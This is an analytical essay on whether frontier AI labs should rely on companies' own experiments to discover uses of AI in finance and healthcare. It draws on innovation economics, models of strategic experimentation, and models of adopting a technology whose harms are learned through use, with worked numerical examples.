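# Should frontier AI labs rely on companies' own experiments to discover how AI is best used in finance and healthcare?

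## The claim that firms, not labs, will find the best uses of AI

Frontier labs, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Their models can draft a letter, summarise a medical record, write software or work through a balance sheet, and the labs sell them to banks, hospitals and almost any other kind of business. It is much less clear how those customers should use the models. One view is that they will have to work it out for themselves through enterprise experimentation, in which staff who know a trade try AI on their own tasks, keep what helps and drop what does not.

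The best-known advocate of this view is Ethan Mollick, who teaches innovation and entrepreneurship at the Wharton School. In *Making AI Work*, Mollick (2025) told company leaders that the major AI companies "release models without knowing how they can be best used" and "especially don't know your industry, organization, or context". This view could easily lead to a policy in which labs give many firms early and equal access to new models and let them find the best uses. Mollick does not propose that policy in the essay, and whether labs should adopt it is a harder question than whether he is right about what they don't know.

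### What a lab sells, and how a firm gets it

Labs mostly sell the use of a model and leave customers to decide what to do with it. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* that Anthropic took in $16.286 billion from metered usage and subscriptions in the first half of 2026, up from $1.163 billion a year earlier.

A firm can buy access to a model in three ways. With a subscription, each employee gets a login to a chat assistant, or to an agent that can open files and carry out multi-step tasks. With an application programming interface (API), the firm's own software sends material to the model and receives an answer, and the lab charges by usage. The third way is to buy through a cloud company that resells the model. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell Anthropic's model Claude, according to InvestmentNews' *Anthropic files for IPO as AI giant nears $1T valuation*,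 so a bank that already rents computing from one of them doesn't need a new supplier. Clerks and nurses with subscriptions can look for uses themselves, but when a firm uses an API, its engineers do the searching and have to learn from the clerks and nurses what to build.

Anthropic's filing describes its API product as giving customers "the primitives", or basic parts, "to build, deploy, and scale their own applications". *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026) also highlights that business users who do not write code spend on average less than $75 a month on Claude. That figure could mean that valuable office uses have yet to be found, that there are fewer of them than enthusiasts think, or that they are cheap to run.

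Programmers design ordinary business software for a specific job, such as payroll, but labs train language models on text, so the models arrive without a list of uses. OpenAI's *Our approach to AI safety* (2023) describes such models as predicting the next words from patterns they have seen before. Their skill with a loan file or a discharge summary is a by-product of that training, and it can surprise people who built specialised tools. MIT Sloan relays an example from Mollick in which OpenAI's GPT-4, with no customisation, outperformed a stock-trading model that Bloomberg had built for $10 million.

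Labs can learn only part of what a model is useful for by testing it. They use benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions with known answers, and Mollick complains that most of these cover trivia, mathematics or coding. The International AI Safety Report 2026 describes an "evaluation gap", as Computer Weekly reported, meaning that benchmark results do not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in practice. The report also calls AI abilities "jagged", meaning that a leading system may manage a difficult task and then fail a simpler one. A lab therefore cannot safely assume that a model with a high score on a medical exam will do good work on a ward.

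People inside the labs say much the same. In *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*, Joanne Jang (2025) wrote as OpenAI's head of model behaviour that staff there are "always humbled after launch, discovering use cases we never imagined". Jang was writing about image generation for the public, which is very different from making lending decisions. But lab staff should be even less able to foresee uses in a field where they have never worked.

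### Leadership, Lab and Crowd

Mollick's essay tries to explain why workers report large gains from AI while companies report only small to moderate ones. He cites a Danish study in which users thought AI halved their working time on 41% of their tasks, and an American survey in which users said it cut 90-minute tasks to 30 minutes. Use at work was also spreading, from just over 30% of American workers in December 2024 to 40% the following April. The time savings are workers' own estimates, which Mollick concedes are never completely accurate, so exaggeration may account for some of the gap. He argues that a faster employee does not by itself make a better organisation, because someone has to change the process around that employee. Firms have lost the habit of doing this, he says, because for decades they bought such changes from consultants and software vendors who sold one general approach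 to many clients, and nobody has a general approach to sell for AI.

Mollick's remedy is a scheme he calls Leadership, Lab and Crowd. The Lab is a team inside the customer's firm, not a frontier lab. The Crowd is the workforce, and he expects most discoveries to come from there, because experienced staff can judge by trial and error whether AI helps with their job in a way that outsiders and juniors cannot. But they hide what they find. At most firms he sees, use of the official chatbot stalls at about 20% of staff, while over 40% of workers admit to using AI at work. Some fear punishment, and others expect managers to think less of their work, cut jobs or raise the quota.

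Leadership is responsible for dealing with those fears. Mollick wants executives to mark out areas where staff may try anything, assure them that they won't lose their jobs for revealing that AI saves them time, and reward useful discoveries. He has seen companies offer vacations, promotions and large cash rewards. The Lab then gathers the Crowd's discoveries, turns them into rough tools, releases them inside the firm and measures the results. It also writes the firm's own tests, so that it can compare models on the firm's work. Mollick wants the Lab to build processes that AI cannot yet handle, and to try each new model in them to see whether it succeeds. This matters for release policy, because such a firm learns from a new model the day it comes out and loses out each month that a release is delayed.

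He has held to the main point since. In May 2026 he told several hundred corporate leaders that "nobody knows anything", including the AI labs, and that anyone who claimed to have the playbook was lying (Lichtenberg, 2026, *‘Nobody knows anything’ and ‘this time is different’*). He also attacked performance targets, arguing that demanding a 10% improvement narrows the uses people look for. In a 2026 essay for The Economist, which Hvylya summarised, he wrote that he was shocked by how many large companies still have no Lab.

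*The Organizational AI Gap* (Mollick, 2026), his latest essay, complicates the case for access. Executives at companies that have adopted AI aggressively keep telling him that a few teams of two or three people have become ten to a hundred times more productive, but that this has led to infighting and strain, with no company-wide boom. A company that gives 10,000 people a powerful AI, he writes, "simply has 10,000 private AI accounts". These are anecdotes, and the productivity figures do not come from measurements. Still, if he is right, large firms now mainly lack coordination, which a lab cannot supply by releasing a model sooner.

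### From advice to policy: four premises

The strongest case for labs relying on firms is that whether AI helps with a task depends on particulars known to the people who do the work, such as which entries in a loan file tend to be wrong, or what a nurse needs to read first at the change of shift. Much of this knowledge is unwritten, and it is spread across so many workplaces that no lab could collect it in advance. Thousands of firms will also test far more uses than a lab's staff could think of. Delay means losing benefits, which is easy to overlook. Jang writes of the ideas and innovations that "never materialize simply because we feared the worst-case scenario". On this view, a lab that wants its models to do the most good should give many firms early access on equal terms and learn from the results.

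That argument needs four things to be true:

1. Labs lack sector knowledge, meaning knowledge of an industry's tasks, data, rules and typical errors.
2. Firms can discover good uses.
3. Broader, more equal and faster access raises the rate of discovery.
4. Labs, firms and regulators can keep the harms of learning in live use acceptable.

There is good evidence that labs don't know the best uses of their models when they release them, but this ignorance may not last, since labs are working to learn more. For Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), researchers interviewed people at 58 companies that use Claude, and heard that the most valuable uses often involved reorganising roles and workplaces around it. The lab learned this from customers after release, as Mollick would predict, but it can now share the lesson with many other customers, which no single bank is placed to do. Labs are also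 building consulting arms to help clients use AI. Mollick finds this odd, and asks why models that good cannot do the deploying themselves, but consulting is also an obvious way for labs to gain sector knowledge they lack.

A firm's trial can make a use of AI look valuable when it is not. Suppose a tool for writing up clinic visits saves ten minutes per visit for the keen doctors who volunteer to test it, but leaves out a drug allergy in one note in a thousand. The doctors will notice the time saved, but someone has to check the notes to find the missing allergies. It is also unclear how many good uses are specific to one sector. MIT's *Humans in the Loop* (2026), which drew on interviews and workshops with more than fifty companies, found that firms in healthcare, insurance, finance, manufacturing and retail all seemed to apply generative AI to the same three problems. One was the tedious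 bottleneck that keeps staff from the work they value. If hospitals and retailers want the same things, a lab could guess many of the uses without them. But firms may all have started with the obvious uses, and a lab would still need a pharmacist to describe a bottleneck in a hospital pharmacy.

The premise about access combines several properties that don't always occur together. Access is broad when many firms can use a model, whatever their size or their relation to the lab. It is equal when they get the same model at the same time on the same terms. A lab could therefore sell a model to every firm but give a few of them access six months early. "Fast" can mean that the lab releases the model soon after training, or that the model answers quickly, which lets a user try more ideas in the same time. In an interview with Stanford Seed (2024), a Stanford programme for entrepreneurs in emerging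 markets, Mollick said that companies "do not have secretly better models" and that Goldman Sachs had no advantage over a small business in how to use AI. That was a fair description when the best models were on public sale. Labs have since restricted some of their strongest models, so equal access now depends on each lab's decision to offer it.

Live use reveals unexpected harms in the same way that it reveals unexpected benefits. OpenAI prepared for people to use its early model GPT-3 for political disinformation, but then found other abuses that it had not foreseen or had not expected to be so common, including spam for dubious medical products. It detected and stopped hundreds of such actors. This supports releasing models and learning from their use, to some extent. A spammer's requests look suspicious to the company that runs the model, but a wrong dose in an otherwise ordinary summary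 looks like any other text, and only someone at the hospital can catch it.

### Why good advice to firms may be poor policy for labs

A firm only has to decide whether to experiment with the model it is offered, and for that decision Mollick's advice to learn faster than its rivals may well be sound. A lab has to decide when to release the model, to whom, with what limits, and how much to spend on finding uses and dangers by other means. It also has to consider harm to people outside the firms that buy the model. A bank can therefore gain from experimenting with a model even if the lab should have tested it for another three months before release.

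Firms and labs also have different interests in what happens to a discovery. Mollick promises an advantage to firms that find uses first, and a firm that wants to keep that advantage will keep its discovery quiet. But a lab that relies on firms' experiments needs to hear what worked and what went wrong. Mollick also reassures company lawyers that no major model trains on business customers' data. That assurance makes experiments easier to approve, but the policy also removes one way a lab might have learned from them.

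OpenAI comes closest to adopting the policy. Its *How we think about safety and alignment* sets out a principle of "iterative deployment", under which the company releases each system partly to learn from real-world use how to make it useful and safe. This still falls short of early and equal access for all. In 2023 OpenAI said it releases new systems gradually, to a steadily broadening group, and that it had spent more than six months on the safety of GPT-4 after training and before public release.

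There are other ways to find uses, and a lab can combine them with enterprise experimentation:

- In developer-led sector products, a lab or software company works with specialists to build a tool for one job, such as reviewing loan files, and sells it ready to use.
- In controlled trials before release, researchers compare work done with and without the AI, under a fixed plan, before it goes on general sale.
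- In staged release to chosen partners, a lab gives the model to a few users and admits more as evidence of safety accumulates.

### Why finance and healthcare are hard cases

When an AI system misreads a scan or an applicant's income, the harm falls on a patient or a borrower who never agreed to take part in an experiment, whereas a dull advertisement can be thrown away. The error may also stay hidden for years, because a bad loan can take that long to default. The risk is greater because AI systems can solve hard cases and still fail easy ones, and a doctor who has watched a system solve a difficult case will naturally trust it with an easy one.

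The data are also confidential. A realistic test of AI on medical records needs real ones, so in the United States HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, applies. Mollick thinks many company bans on AI rest on outdated privacy worries, and points out that labs sell versions that comply with HIPAA. He adds, probably rightly, that a ban mostly drives use underground, where the firm learns nothing from it. But a privacy law governs who may see the data, so a version that complies with it can still give wrong answers.

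Licensed professionals make many of the judgements in finance and healthcare, and they are personally accountable for their decisions. They are best able to tell whether a use of AI is good or only looks good, but their time is expensive, and a cardiologist who is testing prompts has less time for patients.

Regulation creates extra work that other industries mostly avoid. A bank or hospital may have to show a regulator that a process works before relying on it, and the underlying model can change afterward. As Rijo noted, Anthropic's own filing lists fabricated outputs, changing limits on use and the retirement of older models among the risks to its business. A retired model means a week of rewriting prompts for a marketing team, but a hospital that has spent a year checking a tool against its own records may have to check it again.

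## Theory of discovery: who can find uses, and whether they will look

The idea that firms can supply the sector knowledge labs lack rests on an older argument in economics about who should make decisions when the relevant knowledge is scattered. Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, argued that a central board could not plan an economy well because it could never hold all the facts it needed. He conceded that chosen experts might be best placed to command scientific knowledge, but people doing the work hold other useful knowledge. A shipper makes a living from knowing which steamers are about to sail half empty, and a good manager knows which machine is idle. A central board cannot get such facts from statistics, because statistics group together things that differ in ways that matter. Hayek concluded that planners have to leave many decisions to the "man on the spot".

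A lab is in much the same position with one bank branch's loan files as Hayek's central planning board is with local knowledge. But Hayek wrote that others can use local knowledge if the person who has it makes the decision, or if they decide "with his active coöperation", so a lab could use it by building something with loan officers. He also thought that people on the spot need information from elsewhere, and he relied on prices to provide it. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and users all over the world economise without knowing why. Prices are much less useful for discovering uses of AI. A hospital can see what a model costs, but it can't learn from the price which wards elsewhere have found the model worth the money.

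### Sticky information

Eric von Hippel, who studies innovation at MIT, examined what it costs to move local knowledge. In *"Sticky Information" and the Locus of Problem Solving*, von Hippel (1994) defined the stickiness of a piece of information as the extra spending needed to move it to a given place in a form that a given person can use. Some information is sticky because nobody has put it into words, such as the rules that medical experts follow in reaching a diagnosis. Information can also be sticky because there is a lot of it, because the recipient lacks the background to use it, or because its owner charges for it. Von Hippel cites a study of 26 international technology transfers in which moving the know-how made up 19% of project costs on average, and as much as 59%.

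People tend to solve a problem where the "sticky" (hard-to-transfer) information is. If two places hold some of it, the work moves back and forth between them. Von Hippel and Marcie Tyre studied 27 failures of machines that assembled circuit boards, and found that diagnosis moved between the factory and the development lab about twice per failure, and up to seven times, although the drive took two to three hours. None of the facts the engineers needed was very hard to transfer, but they couldn't tell which facts mattered until they had tried things on the factory floor.

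Probably the best theoretical reason to let firms experiment is that their staff often don't realize what a lab needs to know until they see the AI make a mistake. A hospital could easily tell a lab that its nurses abbreviate a drug name in a way that outsiders misread, but nobody there would think to mention it until an AI summary came out wrong.

A producer can avoid much of the back-and-forth by giving customers the tools to solve the problem themselves. Makers of custom chips used to design each chip from a customer's specification and build an expensive prototype, and the customer would typically find faults in it. Later they packaged their knowledge of chip production as design software, which customers used to design the custom part themselves. This arrangement makes economic sense. If a hundred customers need the same facts about production, but each customer's own problem comes up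 only once, packaging the producer's knowledge is worth a hundred times as much as packaging any one customer's. *Shifting Innovation to Users Via Toolkits* (von Hippel and Katz, 2002) describes manufacturers who "abandon the attempt to understand user needs in detail" and hand that work over to users.

An API is a toolkit of this kind, and the "primitives" that Anthropic sells fit the description well. But unlike an API, the chip software kept the customer's design within what the factory could make and let the customer simulate the chip before anyone built it. A hospital that uses an API to draft discharge summaries will get fluent drafts whether or not the model is good at the task.

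Stickiness favors solving problems at the customer's site. But von Hippel (1998), in *Economics of Product Development by Users*, acknowledges that people who solve more problems of one type tend to get better at it, which is a reason to take such problems to specialists. A vendor that has set up loan checks at forty banks will know a good deal that the forty-first bank does not. If information is easy to move, people can solve the problem anywhere, and the case for doing it at the customer's site disappears.

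### When AI moves the knowledge

AI may itself make local knowledge cheaper to move. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, model a firm with a headquarters and local managers. Managers put more effort into learning their local market if they control the assets they work with, whereas headquarters is better at coordinating. As long as the managers' knowledge stays in their heads, local control produces more. Once AI can record that knowledge and pass it on, central control produces more whenever

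λ > 1 + 3α

in a firm with two managers. Here λ is the factor by which joint direction multiplies the return on a manager's effort, and α is the share of the undirected return that the manager could earn without headquarters. If α is 0.2, then joint direction has to raise the return by more than 60%. Central control may still win below that level, since the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

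The model also allows for a headquarters that can't keep track of everything. With ten identical managers and the same α, λ has to exceed about 2.5 if headquarters can keep track of only five of them, but only about 1.24 if it can keep track of all ten. AI lowers this threshold by letting headquarters keep track of more. Simpler software did some of this in the 1980s, when Mrs. Fields Cookies ran a system from headquarters that set when each shop should mix dough, bake and hand out free samples.

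The model applies only loosely to a lab, because a lab doesn't own its customers' branches or wards. Still, a lab or vendor with detailed records from many hospitals could learn things that no single hospital knows. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also describe limits that matter a lot in finance and healthcare. Systems that learn from common cases can fail on rare ones, laws may continue to require human oversight, and local decisions may work better in periods of turbulence and innovation. The last limit is relevant now because new AI models arrive every few months.

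Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, replies that headquarters has unwritten knowledge too, and that AI could make it available to people elsewhere. For example, a restaurant owner could forecast demand and manage stock in ways that once took the resources of a large company. This supports giving broad access to AI, but as Goldfarb says, the decentralizing effect also depends on that access. If labs offered their strongest models only to large institutions, the same technology would strengthen the centre.

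Bakal (2026), in *Knowledge Activation*, points out that more training on public text cannot teach a model a company's private conventions. Yahoo put some of its own into 87 "skills", packages of instructions that an AI agent can load. In an anonymous survey, 67 engineers reported saving an average of 2.6 hours a week, though these are their own estimates and concern software rather than healthcare or finance. Yahoo did this work for its own agents, and a lab would learn little from it unless Yahoo chose to share the result. What labs know about a sector therefore depends partly on what firms will tell them.

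### Uses that someone has to invent

Even a lab that knew all of a bank's present routines might not know the best use of its model there, because the bank may first have to invent new routines. *General Purpose Technologies* (Bresnahan and Trajtenberg, 1995) makes this argument more broadly, about technologies such as the steam engine, the electric motor and the semiconductor, which spread to many industries, kept improving, and owed much of their value to inventions that users made to go with them. A better motor makes it more worthwhile to redesign a factory, and such redesigns in turn increase the incentive to improve the motor.

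Bresnahan and Trajtenberg expected markets to produce too little of this innovation, and to produce it too late. The maker of a technology and its users each receive only part of the gains from their own innovations, because some go to the other side. Users in different industries also help one another without being paid. A hospital that finds a profitable use of AI adds to the demand that finances the next model, which may also benefit a bank. Each side also has to guess what the other will do. A hospital will hesitate to build much around a model it expects the lab to replace soon.

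The argument is weaker where a model fits into an existing routine, such as a doctor using AI to tidy up a letter, because the user doesn't need to invent anything. It is also weaker where a lab and a large customer can agree by contract on matters such as how long a model will stay available and who pays for building around it. The possibility of such contracts supports close partnerships more than broad access. The argument for broad access is that nobody knows in advance which users will come up with the important inventions.

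Some users, whom von Hippel calls lead users in *Democratizing Innovation*, are more likely than others to find new uses. They have a need before most of the market does, and they would gain so much from a solution that they build one themselves. De Freitas, Israeli and colleagues (2026) explain in *Innovating with Generative AI* that existing products have failed these users, which forces them out of familiar ways of thinking. The researchers also doubt that AI trained on text can replace such hands-on experience.

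A lab usually can't identify the lead users, and its biggest customers may not be among them. If it could, it could give a model to a few dozen of them and learn most of what it needed. Even then, not every unusual need predicts what the wider market will want. For example, a transplant unit might build a brilliant tool that no other ward ever needs.

### What a thousand trials find

Suppose that 2% of the uses people try are valuable. A firm that runs 50 independent trials then has about a 64% chance of finding at least one valuable use, because the chance that all 50 miss is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. With 1,000 trials, the chance of finding none is about one in 600 million. This is the simplest argument for broad access, and it is stronger if a few uses are worth far more than the rest. De Freitas and colleagues describe the generation of new ideas as "fundamentally a search for outliers".

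But the trials have to differ. If 1,000 firms all try the same 50 uses, their joint chance of finding a valuable one is still only 64%. MIT's interviews with firms in different industries suggest that their trials overlap a lot. Asking AI models for ideas may increase the overlap. De Freitas and colleagues cite research in which separate sessions with language models produced similar ideas, so an industry explored a narrower range even as individuals became more productive.

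A worse problem is telling which uses are valuable, because some worthless ones look successful in trials. Suppose that companies try 1,000 uses, of which 20 are valuable. If all 20 look successful, and so do 5% of the other 980, the trials produce 20 true finds and 49 false ones. Only 29% of the apparent successes are real. More trials don't improve that percentage, since 10,000 would produce 200 true finds and 490 false ones.

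A firm can improve it by choosing better things to try, which is where sector knowledge helps, or by measuring the results more carefully. For 1,000 trials, the numbers work out like this:

| Valuable uses among those tried | Worthless uses that look successful | True finds | False finds | Share of finds that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5% | 20 | 49 | 29% |
| 10% | 5% | 100 | 45 | 69% |
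| 2% | 1% | 20 | about 10 | 67% |
| 10% | 1% | 100 | 9 | 92% |

A fivefold improvement in either respect raises the share of finds that are real by about the same amount, but better choices also produce five times as many true finds. Given these numbers, Mollick's faith in experienced staff is reasonable if their hunches are that much better than chance.

Testing the apparent successes a second time would catch most errors that are due to chance. If all 49 false finds were of that kind, only two or three would pass again. But many errors will recur. The clinic tool that drops an allergy from one note in a thousand has an 82% chance of completing a trial of 200 notes without doing so, so it will probably pass a second trial of that size. De Freitas and colleagues describe another error that repetition won't remove, in which people give AI-written product ideas higher scores because the ideas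 read smoothly. To prevent this, they suggest putting all ideas into a common format and hiding who wrote them. Staff who judge a use of AI by reading its output could make the same mistake.

Trials can also miss valuable uses. In *Exploring the Innovation Opportunities for Pre-trained Models*, Park, Forlizzi and Zimmerman (2025) built prototypes for tasks such as scanning résumés and standardising references, but could get almost none of them to an acceptable level. They couldn't easily tell whether they had written poor prompts or asked too much of the models. If half of all valuable uses fail in this way, 1,000 trials yield 10 true finds and the same 49 false ones. Some of those prototypes would probably work with today's models, so a firm has good reason to record its failed trials and rerun them on each new model.

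### What a faster model speeds up

A faster model lets people run more trials in a week, up to a point. Suppose a clerk spends 30 minutes setting up and judging each trial and 30 minutes waiting for the model. That allows 40 trials in a 40-hour week. A model ten times as fast cuts the wait to three minutes and allows about 73. An instant model would allow only 80, because the clerk still needs half an hour for each. If an AI agent took over the judging too, the number of trials could rise much further, but the agent's mistakes would affect which uses passed.

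A better model doesn't make outcomes such as loan defaults appear any sooner. A bank testing a new way to screen applicants has to wait at least 12 months to learn whether borrowers are still paying after 12 months, and a hospital has to wait 90 days to learn whether fewer patients return within 90 days. Old records can shorten the wait only partly, because a bank can see how its past loans turned out but not what would have happened to the applicants it rejected. The bank could instead measure something quicker, such as how often a second clerk agrees with the AI. But the clerk and the AI can easily agree on a bad loan, so the bank would more often conclude that a use works when it doesn't.

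Faster experimentation can therefore do harm if measurement doesn't keep up. A bank that nearly doubles its trials, but can follow only a handful of uses to their outcomes, has to judge more of them on first impressions. Earlier release helps in a different way, by letting a bank that gets a model six months sooner start its 12-month trial six months sooner. The result's usefulness still depends on whether the lab has replaced the model by the time the trial ends.

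### Why a firm may leave the trial to its rival

Even a firm that can find good uses may decide not to look. Suppose a trial costs 10 and has a 0.2 chance of success. Success is worth 30 to the firm that runs it and another 30 to a rival that copies it. The first firm expects to get back 0.2 × 30 = 6, which is less than the cost, so it declines. The two firms together would expect 0.2 × 60 = 12, a net gain of 2. If nine rivals could copy the use, the combined expected benefit to all ten firms would be 60, and the first firm would still decline.

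A cheaper trial may not solve the problem. If the trial cost 5, the firm would expect to gain 1 by running it, but 6 by copying the result of its rival's trial. Each firm would prefer the other to go first, so both may wait.

In the "two-armed bandit", a standard model of experimentation, a gambler chooses between two slot machines without knowing how well they pay. *Strategic Experimentation* (Bolton and Harris, 1999) extends the model to several players who face the same choice and can learn from one another's attempts. What a trial reveals becomes a public good, so players are tempted to let others provide it. But Bolton and Harris also found that the prospect of others experimenting later encourages a player to experiment now, so that the others' results arrive sooner. For example, a bank that tries AI on fraud alerts and gets a promising result may prompt five other banks to try it,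 and then learn from all five.

Both effects depend on firms facing similar problems. If a use that works at a large bank fails at a small credit union, the credit union has less to gain by waiting, but it also learns less from what the bank does. Sticky information has a similar effect because, as von Hippel noted, it can keep valuable knowledge from leaking to competitors. A use that depends on one hospital's unwritten habits is hard to copy, so that hospital has more reason to search for it, but other hospitals benefit less from the discovery.

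### What secrecy protects, and what it costs

The obvious way for a firm to stop rivals from copying a discovery is to keep it secret. Suppose secrecy raises the value of a success to the firm from 30 to 55, because no competitor can match it. The firm then expects 11 from a trial that costs 10, so it runs the trial. The total gain is 1, compared with 2 from an openly shared trial, but the firm wouldn't have run the trial without secrecy.

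Secrecy can also encourage experiments. *Strategic Experimentation with Private Payoffs* (Renault, Solan and Vieille, 2025) analyses two players who can see each other's choices but not each other's results. If one player keeps using a new technology, the other can't tell whether the first has succeeded or is still trying, and becomes more hopeful. Each player therefore has a reason to continue, since continuing may draw the other into experiments that both can learn from.

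Consider a technology with an even chance of being good. Each trial costs 1. If the technology is good, a trial pays 10 one time in five, and if it is bad, a trial never pays. After each failure a player's belief p that the technology is good falls to

0.8p / (0.8p + 1 − p)

so one failure takes it from 0.5 to about 0.44, and five take it to about 0.25. If the players discount the future by 10% a round, the formulas of Renault and colleagues imply that players who see each other's results will give up after five failures between them. Seven would be best for the pair. If the results are private, and the players don't randomise their choices, they will run between seven and fourteen trials before giving up. Secrecy removes the shortage of experiments in this model, but it can also cause up to twice as many as are worthwhile.

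In an earlier paper with the same title, Heidhues, Rady and Strack (2015) also found that private results can allow players to reach the best amount of experimentation. This holds only if certain conditions are met, including that the players start out optimistic enough.

Banks differ from these players in two ways. A single success proves to a player that the technology is good, but most of the apparent successes in the 1,000 trials above were false. A bank that takes a competitor's continued use of AI as a sign that it works may therefore be copying a false success. The players also lose nothing when others learn of their success, whereas a trading firm with a better way to read earnings reports could lose its whole advantage.

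*Democratizing Innovation* also has a chapter on why users often reveal their innovations freely. A doctor can gain a reputation by publishing a good method, and a hospital loses little if one 500 miles away copies its discharge letters. So labs can probably expect more openness from hospitals than from trading desks.

A lab benefits when any firm shares what it finds. Von Hippel observed that the supplier of a proprietary program can profit from improvements that users don't protect, because those improvements work only with the program. A lab could pay firms to experiment and report back. The firm that refused to spend 10 on a trial would agree if the lab paid it a little over 4 per trial, or a little over 20 per success. Paying per success would also reward false finds. At the rates in the search example, the lab would pay for 49 false finds for every 20 true ones, unless it waited for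 evidence of the outcome.

If firms keep their results to themselves, other firms will repeat their failures, which make up 980 of every 1,000 trials in the search example. A lab may be able to see from its usage records that a bank is sending it more loan files, but only the bank will know whether those loans went bad.

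## Theory of unknown harms: how fast to deploy while still learning

Trials that reveal good uses of AI will also reveal harms, including some nobody predicted. The fourth premise of the case for relying on firms is that labs, firms and regulators can keep those harms acceptable while still learning. Economists have studied this as a question of speed. Faster adoption brings the benefits sooner, but it leaves more people dependent on the technology if it proves harmful. Economists disagree about the right speed, mostly because they assume different things about how people discover harms.

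### The case for starting slowly

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) model an economy with many sectors, each of which can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may have a hidden flaw. If it does, a "disaster" will happen at some unknown date, and every sector using the technology will start to suffer damage. The more capable the technology has become, the worse the damage. Some sectors can then switch back, but others can't. Nobody knows at the start whether a disaster is coming, though each year without one makes it less likely.

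Society should let a sector switch when

gain now > μ × λ × η × loss

Here μ is the current probability that the technology is flawed, λ is the yearly rate at which a flaw comes to light if there is one, and η is the chance that the sector can't switch back. The loss is the present value of everything society would lose if the sector were stuck. Acemoglu and Lensman's illustration starts with μ at 20%, λ at 5% and η at 50%. These multiply to 0.005, so a sector should switch only if the loss is less than 200 times the yearly gain. If no flaw comes to light for twenty years, μ falls to about 8% and the limit rises to about 475 times the yearly gain.

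Adoption should therefore begin in sectors where the damage would be small, then expand to others as confidence grows. By this rule, an advertising agency would adopt AI well before an intensive care unit, unless the unit had much more to gain.

Faster progress can be a reason for slower adoption, because the potential damage grows along with the technology. In the illustration, full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old one, and almost 60 years if it grows 1.8 points faster. But the formula implies that the first sectors switch after about 18 years in the slower case and 9 in the faster one, so faster progress brings the safest uses forward and delays the most dangerous ones. These figures are not forecasts. The illustration assumes that the two technologies start out equally good, so there is nothing to gain from switching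 at first, whereas firms already find AI useful. In sectors where the damage would be smaller than the technology's output, faster progress is instead a reason to adopt sooner.

Unregulated firms will adopt the technology too early if they bear only part of the damage. Sectors may also adopt it in the wrong order, because a sector that could do great damage to society may bear little of that damage itself. Acemoglu and Lensman show that a tax on use can correct both problems if the regulator sets it separately for each sector. A simpler policy is to bar the most dangerous sectors from using the technology until a set date. Acemoglu and Lensman call this a regulatory sandbox, although that term usually means a supervised pilot.

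### When only use reveals the harm

*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion with a simpler model. In the first of two periods, a planner chooses how widely to use AI. If AI is harmful, the chance of discovering this before the second period equals the share of full use, so 30% use gives a 30% chance. If the planner can stop using AI after bad news, learning is a reason to adopt it faster. Even a planner who expects AI to do more harm than good in the first period may want to use it everywhere to find out whether it is harmful, as long as the expected loss isn't too large. If use is irreversible, an optimistic planner should hold back somewhat, while a pessimistic one may still have reason to try AI on a limited scale.

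The two papers differ on one assumption. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society learns about harm at the same speed however many sectors use the technology. They defend this as a simplification because people can recognise many misuses without widespread adoption, but they concede that society might learn something from early adoption. Gans calls their assumption "lab learning" because it means finding the harm without putting the technology on the market. If society can learn as much by waiting as by using the technology, it has no reason to risk using it in order to learn.

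Each assumption fits some harms. Gans accepts that testing before sale works for drugs and building materials, but doubts it can predict how people will change their behaviour in response to AI. OpenAI was surprised by abuses of GPT-3 once people were using it, which fits Gans's view better.

Waiting also helps only as far as safety research turns the time into protection. Gan (2026) makes this point in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, which models the danger of humans losing control of AI. Nobody has measured how productive safety research is. Gan distinguishes the danger of running a model from that of training a stronger one. Slower adoption by banks and hospitals would do little about the second danger if labs kept training stronger models for their own use.

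### A pilot or a full release?

Suppose a group of hospitals, planning for two periods, is considering an AI tool that drafts drug orders. Full use would yield benefits of 10 per period. There is a 10% chance that the tool is harmful, in which case full use would also cause harm of 150 per period.

If they release the tool everywhere now, they gain 10 in the first period and expect harm of 0.1 × 150 = 15. If the tool proves harmful they withdraw it after one period, so the second period is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. The total is

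10 − 15 + 9 = 4

This is Gans's model with numbers filled in. If the hospitals couldn't learn, they would expect to lose 5 in every period and should never start. Because they can learn and withdraw, a full release is worthwhile if the chance of harm is below 12.5%, rather than below 6.7% as it would be without learning.

But the hospitals could also try the tool on 5% of orders first. That cuts both the benefit and the harm in the first period to a twentieth. If the pilot always reveals a harmful tool, it is worth

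0.5 − 0.75 + 9 = 8.75

A real pilot might miss the harm. Let d be the probability that it reveals a harmful tool. The hospitals then have a 0.1 × (1 − d) chance of going on to full use of a harmful tool, which would cost them a net 140 in the second period. The pilot is therefore worth 8.75 − 14(1 − d), or

14d − 5.25

This is more than the 4 from full release only if d is above about 0.66. Tests without any live use, for example on old records, avoid the small loss during the pilot, so they are worth slightly more if they are equally good at revealing harm:

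| Chance of revealing a harmful tool | Value of a 5% pilot | Value of testing without live use | Value of full release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 8.75 | 9 | 4 |
| 80% | 5.95 | 6.2 | 4 |
| 50% | 1.75 | 2 | 4 |
| 5% | −0.25 | 0 | 4 |

In the last row, a clean result is such weak evidence that the hospitals should not move to full use. Gans's assumption implies this row because 5% use gives a 5% chance of discovery. Full release is clearly the best choice in this case. Under Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption, waiting reveals the harm as often as full release does, so full release is always worth 5 less than waiting.

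How fast to deploy depends on how quickly the chance of discovering a harm rises with use. Gans assumes it rises linearly, but for many harms we probably learn far more from the first few thousand cases than from the next few thousand. Gans may well agree in practice, since *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, a newspaper-style essay from the same year, calls for more small-scale experiments to find harms while it is still possible to limit the damage.

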